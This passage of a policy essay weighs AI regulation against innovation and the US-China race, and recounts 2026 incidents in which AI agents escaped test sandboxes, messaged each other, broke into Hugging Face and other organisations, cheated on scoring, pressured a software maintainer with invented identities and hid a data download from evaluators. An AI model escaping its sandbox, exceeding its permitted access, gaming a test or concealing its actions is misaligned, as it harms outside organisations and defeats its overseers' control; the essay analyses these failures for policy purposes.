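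Later research supports a more modest version of the hypothesis. In *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed two decades of studies. They report that Europe's carbon market increased low-carbon innovation by 30% among the companies it covered, compared with similar companies outside it. But they found little evidence that such inventions fully offset the companies' costs from regulation. In the largest study of US factories, strict air pollution rules reduced productivity by an estimated 4.8%, with nearly all of the loss in the first year. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that regulation harmed trade, jobs and productivity in heavily polluting industries, but that these effects were small compared with ordinary fluctuations in production.

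Regulation can therefore change what companies invent as well as how much. For frontier AI, the counterpart of clean technology would be better ways to test models, secure them and keep them under control. However, nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI model as precisely as an agency can measure the sulphur dioxide from a chimney. If a test is poor, developers might get better at passing it without making their models safer.

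### When nobody knows what the rules will be

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that uncertainty about rules discourages investment more consistently than the rules themselves do. A company about to spend money it cannot recover has a reason to wait until the law is clear. They cite a study in which the first company to introduce a new type of medical device spent about a third longer in the US approval process than the companies that followed. The delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance.

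Some of their other evidence is further from technology law, including a study of uncertainty about monetary policy. Uncertainty about a rule is also hard to separate from fear of the rule. A developer that doesn't know whether Congress will require a licence might invest more if Congress ruled licensing out, and less if Congress required it. The research is a good argument for settling the rules early and explaining them clearly, but it does not show that strict rules do little harm to innovation.

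Some forms of regulatory restraint can also leave companies uncertain about the rules. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws put no federal rule in their place, so companies still had to prepare for laws that a court might strike down. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that the order may itself disrupt innovation. Staged regulation has a similar weakness if developers cannot predict when a trigger will apply or what it will require.

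### Evidence from AI itself

When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, expected the law to cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and the think tank opposed it. Both estimates covered rules for uses such as hiring software, but not the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

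Companies have also kept AI products out of Europe. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its new AI features there because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later, Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, in a dispute over training on Europeans' personal data. Neither case involved a rule about catastrophic risk. Both companies stood to gain if regulators gave way, so their explanations deserve some caution, but European users did have to wait, and Apple's features didn't reach iPhones in the EU until spring 2025.

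In the United States, the complaints are mostly about the variety of state laws. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, calls it "a tax on experimentation" in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*. He writes that Colorado's law on AI discrimination would force national banks and insurers to either rebuild their models for one state or remove features everywhere. His evidence is the number of state bills and laws, and he doesn't estimate what compliance costs. Laye has a business interest in lighter rules, but he would make the few companies that train the largest models publish safety protocols and report critical incidents.

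Comparisons of investment are even harder to interpret. Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and critics often blame regulation. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that Europe also has less venture capital and a patchwork of national legal systems. A simple comparison with the United States cannot separate these causes.

### What carries over to frontier developers

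The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so its costs are a poor guide to those of a law whose main duties fall on a few very large developers. The French study is more useful because the frontier laws also have thresholds. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million and developers earn a profit of 10% on their revenue. The audit would take 4% of profits from a developer with revenue of $500 million, a heavier burden than the 2.6% in France, but only 0.1% from one with revenue of $20 billion. Any reluctance to grow should therefore appear near the threshold. It may be weak even there, because the audit would cost about the same if the company doubled in size.

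Some evidence supports Frazier's point that exempt start-ups may still pay for a large developer's compliance. Frey and Presidente found that firms outside Europe that relied on digital products and services from EU suppliers also lost about 2% of their profits, probably because the suppliers passed on their costs. But if a developer with $20 billion in revenue passed on the whole cost of a $2 million audit, its prices would rise by only 0.01%.

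Delay could cost developers far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in $100 million a month more than the model it replaces, a 30-day review costs its developer about $100 million, or fifty times as much as the audit. The privacy studies are of little help in estimating this cost, because the GDPR does not generally make companies wait for approval before a launch. The research on medical devices is more relevant, and it suggests that the length of the wait depends partly on how clearly the regulator explains its requirements.

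There are too few frontier developers on either side of the threshold for a study to copy the French design. A better study would compare when the same model becomes available in the EU and elsewhere. Researchers could check whether the European delay grew after August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and whether it grew more for models above 10²⁵ operations than for models just below. Privacy and competition law apply to both groups, so a difference between them would suggest that the AI Act's duties on the largest models caused the extra delay.

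Such a comparison would measure delay. To learn whether the delay reduced innovation, researchers could follow the thousands of businesses that use these models and see whether those that got a model late introduced fewer new products than similar businesses that got it early. This would still not capture models that a developer decided not to build, or changes it made for every market at once to satisfy European law.

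## What the incidents of 2026 show about voluntary safeguards

Rules that delay developers are easier to justify if the developers' own safety measures have serious gaps. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The developers' own precautions were the main protection against this, because hardly any AI law covered how companies run such tests.

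### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to decide what safeguards the released versions need. It runs the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the isolation first failed in May, while the company was training research models it did not intend to release. Agents found a way onto the internet. They also began leaving one another messages in a shared software service, although they were supposed to work separately.

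An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the problem in July did not realise what it meant. After the agents' activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier.

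The test behind the breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and some searched other companies' computers for answers. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most already had an answer obtained by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring software would reject it. The software did not check for cheating, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

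Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings, says about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the result.

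Some agents took no part and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Another agent first noted in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the breach. It has software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running it on these tests. It had also left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT made a model less likely to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it has since improved the software using knowledge of what happened, so the July version might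 have done worse. Still, the failure was largely that OpenAI did not apply its existing tools to these tests, and a government could require companies to use such tools without waiting for new research.

### Breaches at other companies

OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic said it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The models' instructions described a fictional network with a secret hidden on one machine, but the organisations the models broke into were real. In September Anthropic found a fourth case of unauthorised access to outside systems (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). Meta disclosed a breach by one of its models on 5 August, and Google confirmed on 18 September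 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

These cases are not independent. The start-up Irregular was running the tests for Meta and Google and, according to the Associated Press, in earlier cases too. Irregular attributed Meta's breach to a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Several of the breaches may therefore reflect one contractor's mistake more than the habits of four companies. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents overcame their isolation rather than finding internet access left open by accident.

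In another test, which the UK AI Security Institute ran over the summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave like this.

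### How long disclosure took

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Gemini's hacking of three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
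| Attempted hacking of Canada's national library and archive | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Transluce, an AI research laboratory |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |

Transluce thought the activity in the Canadian case resembled that of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link it to them.

The Medicare case caused the most diplomatic trouble. An OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public 98 days later, after a call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. His government said the portal held only aggregate data and the agent had obtained no personal information.

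Part of such a delay occurs before the company discovers the incident. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which draws on reporting by *Fortune*, describes four more cases from June, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September. In one, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found. In another, an agent changed an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, and did not report its actions to the evaluators. At the time, OpenAI's public incident page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and the company had identified or published them months later.

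Nobody outside the companies can say how common such events are. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures evidently count different things, and many of the incidents under investigation may turn out to be trivial. Advocates of regulation can reasonably say that the companies decided what to count and when to disclose it.

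### What the companies did without a statute

Advocates of regulatory restraint can also point to OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach. The company found on 20 July that its agents were connected to the breach and announced this the next day. It published a technical report and gave the investigators access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI says the work on new safeguards delayed its research significantly. Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must now pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

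In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. A release test could hardly have achieved more in that case. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

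Some of these disclosures were prompted. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible. Silence would therefore have been risky for OpenAI. Google's disclosure followed a journalist's questions. Anthropic's search through its own records is better evidence of voluntary candour, though it began only after OpenAI's case had shown what to look for.

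The companies can also loosen their commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change can be defended as a response to competitive pressure, but that pressure is also a reason for a rule that binds every developer.

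### The White House Accord

After the breach, even the legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked developers, in a letter on 4 September, to negotiate a voluntary pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not regard the pact as a substitute for legislation.

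On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models during training and use, including for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
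- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The first commitment is broader than a test before release because it also covers training, where the trouble at OpenAI began. An outside auditor checking whether OpenAI's monitoring worked might also have found that the company was not using it on its cyberattack tests.

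But each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit, tell the victims of a breach, or stop using a model that fails. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories themselves say it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology changes.

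The accord may still have some legal effect. If a company publicly promises an audit and does not carry it out, a state could use ordinary consumer law to accuse it of deceiving the public.

### California's use of existing law

California has already made such a claim. On 16 November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging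 Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The case supports the argument for restraint, since a state official used general laws to challenge the company about four months after the breach. The fines might be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements. The more important request is for an order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models.

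The suit also shows how hard it is to investigate without a disclosure law. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Their accounts also differ on how OpenAI learned of the breach. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but in its August account OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

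### Harms that have not appeared

The known damage from these incidents was modest. For example, the Philadelphia police website marked Anthropic's false tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that dangerous behaviour will become apparent while the harm is still small. The incidents are weaker evidence about biological weapons, where even the first serious incident might cause great harm.

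The best direct evidence on that risk comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling steps in the production of a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The share who completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main measure, did not differ significantly between the two groups (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without).

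That result counts against the claim that AI had already made novices competent at such work. However, fewer than ten people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the trial leaves open how much a 2026 model would help. A government that waits for a trial like this on each new generation of models will usually have results only for an older generation.

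### Which rules would have made a difference

A duty to monitor models during training and testing would probably have had the greatest effect on the Hugging Face breach. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, now wants the state to add such a duty. To address the breaches at Meta and Google, the law would also have to cover contractors such as Irregular, or make developers responsible for them.

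Reporting laws would have done less than their supporters might expect. SB 53 was in force in July, but it makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the law did not apply to OpenAI's breach, an omission that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls a mistake. A broader definition would have changed little in that case, because OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly within two days of its first alert. It could have revealed Google's breaches months earlier, but only if Google already knew about them. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no reason to look harder for breaches. Reporting rules work better when companies must also review their test records, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

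Lehane's proposal that developers promptly notify affected organisations fits the Medicare case best. Under this rule, Australia could have examined its systems sooner, even if nobody had told the public. The rule would not have prevented the access, and it too would have depended on how soon OpenAI discovered the access.

Licensing or compulsory testing before release would not have stopped any of the test breaches, since they happened before or apart from a release. The agents escaped while developers were testing them for dangerous abilities, so a law that required more such tests without setting standards for the sandbox would create more opportunities for escape.

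Depending on its timing, an annual audit might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The continuous verifier in the FRONTIER Act would have had a better chance of finding it, because the first signs appeared about six weeks before the breach and the verifier could have asked for the records at any time. The bill's emergency orders would probably not have applied, because they require an imminent catastrophic risk and what OpenAI knew in early July looked like a security problem in an internal service.

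OpenAI might have avoided the breach if, before resuming testing, it had connected that problem with what its staff had seen in May. The company has since begun to set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, but it can change those rules as long as they are voluntary.

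## Whether rivalry with China is a reason not to regulate

One objection to binding rules, even if they could have prevented some of the breaches of 2026, is that they would help China. On this view, the country that leads in AI will gain lasting military and economic power, and rules slow the leader down, so rules meant to make Americans safer would leave their country less secure. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe this idea as central to the Trump administration's turn against regulation.

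### The argument as its supporters make it

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He added that authoritarian governments were already using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July under the title "Winning the Race", predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

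AI companies made similar claims in their submissions on the plan. OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI has since asked for some binding rules, but the argument remains influential. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, President Trump gave the American lead over China as his reason for postponing his order on model reviews in May 2026. Ferguson also describes Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, which has raised more than $125 million and says that AI rules would let China gain superiority.

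The most systematic reply comes from Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them. He argues that it could do so only if three premises all hold:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly close.
- Rules slow developers down enough to affect the outcome.
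- Reaching the frontier first without rules brings more security than it costs.

Abiri rejects all three. On the second, he argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, though the research on privacy, labour and environmental law is more mixed. The first and third depend on facts about AI and about China.

### How far ahead the United States is

When Abiri wrote, the American lead on a popular chatbot ranking had almost disappeared. More recent measures suggest the lead is small but has lasted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of capability, and every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American.

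| Comparison | Period | Average or range of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind US models, general capability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed models, general capability (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed models, cyber tasks (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
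| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro behind closed models, cyber tasks (AISI) | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The cyber figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Both models it names are Chinese. Since Chinese companies produce many of the best open-weight models, the Chinese lag in 2026 may have been shorter than the seven-month average.

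The measures differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found that the gap had narrowed on cyber tasks, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. The difficulty of the test also affects the result. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels.

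Published tests may also make the followers look closer than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's figure, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. The analysis also notes that test scores could overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them in a way that lowers their scores.

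Even an eight-month lead is small given the US advantage in computing power. US companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). Arbel and Tokson attribute the small lead to how easily AI knowledge spreads. Researchers publish their methods and change employers. Companies release open models, and competitors train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

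A competitor can also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up the follower as well.

Abiri's first premise therefore makes two claims, and the evidence supports only one. American developers have kept a lead for more than three years, so he is wrong to treat it as short-lived. But the lead is not growing in a way that would make China give up, which the policy of winning first and regulating later requires. A government following that policy would have no obvious date on which to start regulating.

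### What a delay would do to a lead

Suppose Washington required a 30-day review before each release and Chinese developers faced no new delay. If American companies kept working on the next model during each review, every release would come a month late, but the delays would not accumulate. A seven-month lead would shrink to six months, or to about four with a 90-day review.

Rules that slow research itself would be more damaging. If American progress ran 10% slower and Chinese progress kept its old pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in 70 months. If American progress ran 25% slower, the lead would disappear in 28 months. These figures are too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, because they would slow down too. Delaying a release also delays distillation, since competitors cannot collect answers from a model that nobody outside the company can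 use.

How much a rule reduces the American lead over China depends largely on whether it delays a product or slows the work behind it. A review before release mostly delays the product.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Seven months could matter much more in future. Some people in the industry expect models to do most of the work of building their successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a June 2026 interview with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, describes their reasoning that once a model can write the code for the next one, progress becomes so fast that nobody else can catch up.

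If AI speeds up AI research, a constant lag in time can become a growing gap in capability. Suppose American developers build a model that doubles the speed of their research, and Chinese developers build an equivalent one seven months later. In those seven months, the Americans make 14 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The Chinese developers, now also working at double speed, take seven months to cover the same ground. They are still seven months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled, and it would keep growing with each further doubling of research speed.

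Arbel and Tokson argue that such a lead would not bring a lasting victory unless the leading country used it to conquer or permanently cripple its rival. Even a very advanced system, they add, might not disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. They also expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025).

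Those points weaken the reply but do not defeat it. A country can gain a great deal from a few months of much better cyber weapons or faster weapons research, even without permanent dominance. If AI does speed up research this much, rules that limit how developers use their models internally would slow research more than they do today. A review that applied only before public release might slow it very little, since the company could keep using the model for research while it waited.

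The same scenario makes theft more serious. A competitor that copied the weights of the best American model would not have to wait seven months, and would also get a model that was already helping to build the next one.

### Chips and the meaning of restraint

The US advantage in chips may do more than light regulation to preserve its lead over China in AI. Buchanan and Collins, who worked on AI in the Biden White House, call China's inability to make advanced AI chips in large quantities its one "devastating disadvantage". US export controls increase that disadvantage by restricting sales of the best chips and the machines that make them. If progress depends more and more on computing power, the controls could widen the US lead.

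Abiri is more doubtful. DeepSeek trained its leading model on weaker chips designed to comply with the controls, and shortages have pushed Chinese engineers to use each chip more efficiently. This shows that the controls have not stopped Chinese progress, but not how close China would be without them. Arbel and Tokson's examples of leads that lasted decades are stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. AI hardware is much closer to these examples than AI software, which is easy to copy.

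Export controls are also regulation, since they bar American companies from selling a profitable product. New restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost the chipmaker Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. People who support these controls already accept that government should sometimes restrict the industry for security reasons.

The Trump administration has relaxed some of these controls while citing the race with China as a reason to oppose other rules. In December 2025, it announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. According to Kahl, the administration believed the sales would earn revenue and spread American technical standards without endangering the US lead. That may be correct, but if the lead is secure enough to allow these sales, it is harder to argue that a month of testing would endanger it.

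Mallaby would go further and trade some of the controls for Chinese help in keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists. He cares less about the size of the American lead than about what happens when a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

### Building AI and using it

A country can have the best models and still get less from AI than its rival does. Mallaby calls the opposite belief the "singularity delusion". In his view, however capable a model is, companies and armies that want to use it still have to sort out liability, customers' consent and internal politics, and the country still needs data centres and electricity to run it.

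He found that Chinese companies focus strongly on applications. Huawei, for example, uses AI cameras to inspect the undersides of the high-speed trains between Beijing and Shanghai, a job that mechanics used to do. Kahl sees several contests, over models, computing power, global standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. He considers it plausible that the United States will lead in some and China in others, with no overall winner.

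Buchanan and Collins make the same point about military technology, noting that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany was the first to master its use. They want American forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models with strict safeguards. In return, the government would help developers with energy, foreign talent and security.

If adoption matters most, the race argument applies to different rules from the ones its supporters usually attack. Auditing five or six frontier developers would hardly affect whether a hospital or a factory uses AI, but a badly drafted law on AI in insurance or medicine could greatly affect adoption in those fields. Rules can also help adoption, as with electronic signatures and drones. Buchanan and Collins add the example of nineteenth-century American railways, where requirements for standard track widths, air brakes and couplings made trains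 faster and safer. Standard tests for AI models might likewise reassure cautious buyers, although nobody has yet shown that they do.

### Whether speed without rules makes a country safer

Abiri tests his third premise over three periods, beginning with the dangers already present. He concentrates on disinformation. In May 2023, for instance, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. He argues that companies have little reason to label synthetic media or limit its spread unless the law gives them one. But such laws would apply mainly to media platforms and would barely slow the training of frontier models. A foreign intelligence service could also use an open model that adds no label. This part of his case is therefore better evidence that the race argument is too broad than that rules for frontier developers improve security.

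His main concern for the next few years is biological weapons. He relies mostly on experts' warnings that models can supply instructions and solve problems at each step. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit to novices on its main measure, so the danger is still a forecast, as it was when Abiri wrote.

Cybersecurity now offers better evidence. AISI's figures imply that abilities found only in closed American models become available to anyone about four to seven months later. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objection in the joint test.

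This evidence supports part of the case for keeping a lead. If American companies find a new class of software flaws first, defenders have several months to repair them before criminals have equally good tools. But those months are useful only if the developer shares the model with defenders early and keeps it from attackers, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos. A developer that rushed to sell the model to everyone would lose most of the advantage.

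Supporters of the race argument can correctly answer that no American law will stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. This limits what domestic rules can achieve and is a reason to spend more on defence and to negotiate with China, but it does not make an untested American model safer.

Abiri's last period concerns systems that match or exceed people at planning and strategy. Those who want to race argue that democracies must build them first, so that authoritarian governments do not decide how the world uses them. He replies that a country that builds such a system but cannot control it has won nothing, and that a rival could steal the system. Arbel and Tokson make the same objection to deploying a superintelligent system before anyone knows how to make it reliable.

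Another argument for speed is that researchers need the newest models to learn how to control them. Abiri answers that they already have access and still cannot solve the problem. This is one of his weaker replies, because much of the evidence he cites for deceptive behaviour in AI comes from researchers who studied advanced models. Researchers' need for access is a good reason to let safety research continue during a review, but not to skip the review.

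### China's own rules

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, earlier than the EU or any US state with a frontier law, though people who make the race argument often assume that Chinese developers work without regulation. The rules cover services offered to the public. Providers must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". Separate rules require labels on synthetic media.

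These rules have sometimes caused long delays. Chinese media blamed the security assessment for holding back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. Abiri writes that most leading models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

The Chinese government has also worried about falling behind. Its final rules of 2023 were much lighter than the draft, which would have required a licence for every service and made providers guarantee that their output was true. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks the approach is lenient enough to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer the government's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

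China does regulate AI, but its rules do not necessarily burden developers as much as the laws now proposed in Washington would burden American ones. China's strictest requirements concern political content. Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks, which shows that Chinese rules did not ensure effective safeguards against that danger before release. An American law on catastrophic risk could therefore impose burdens that Chinese competitors do not yet face. Those burdens would be easier to bear if they were about as large as the delays Chinese companies already accept to comply with censorship rules.

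### Which rules would protect a lead

The race argument most clearly supports rules on securing model weights. Buchanan and Collins expect Chinese spies to concentrate on weights because stealing a model saves the cost and time of training one. They want the government to share intelligence about hacking attempts, help companies vet foreign staff, and hold companies that work on national security to strict standards. Arbel and Tokson observe that models are stored in private companies' networked data centres, which are easier to break into than classified government facilities.

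Developers probably have too little reason to provide this security on their own, because a developer would lose only some business from a theft that would end the whole country's lead. A binding standard would still slow researchers somewhat, since fewer people could access the weights and every transfer would need approval.

The argument also supports confidential testing and reporting, which would show officials how large the lead is and how long defenders have to prepare, with little delay to development. Reports of distillation campaigns would help officials judge both, but competing developers may not share them voluntarily. Public disclosure needs more care because a detailed account of a model's methods or weaknesses could help competitors.

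Complaints about a patchwork of state laws support a single federal standard, but they do not support having no standard at all. The White House's March 2026 framework called on Congress to preempt state AI laws and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress did both and passed no other safety rules, American developers could move somewhat faster, but nobody outside the companies would have to check the security of the models on which the American lead depends.

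The race argument is strongest against long or open-ended limits on research, such as a cap on the computing power that developers may use or a pause that applies only in the United States. These would reduce the US lead for as long as they lasted, and a fast-moving rival could eventually pull ahead. The lead would shrink much less if China accepted the same limits at the same time.

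## Why states might seek security together

China might accept limits on its developers for reasons unrelated to the American lead. A model built in one country can do damage in another, so China and the United States each have an interest in how carefully the other's companies work, as do countries that build no frontier models.

### Harm that crosses borders

Cyberattacks routinely cross borders. The AI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 belonged to an American company, and Australia had no say in how that company ran its tests. A pathogen made with an AI model's help could spread to a country that had banned that model. A system that escaped its developer's control might copy itself onto computers abroad. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's idea of a closed group of democratic states because neither of the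 last two dangers would stop at the group's borders.

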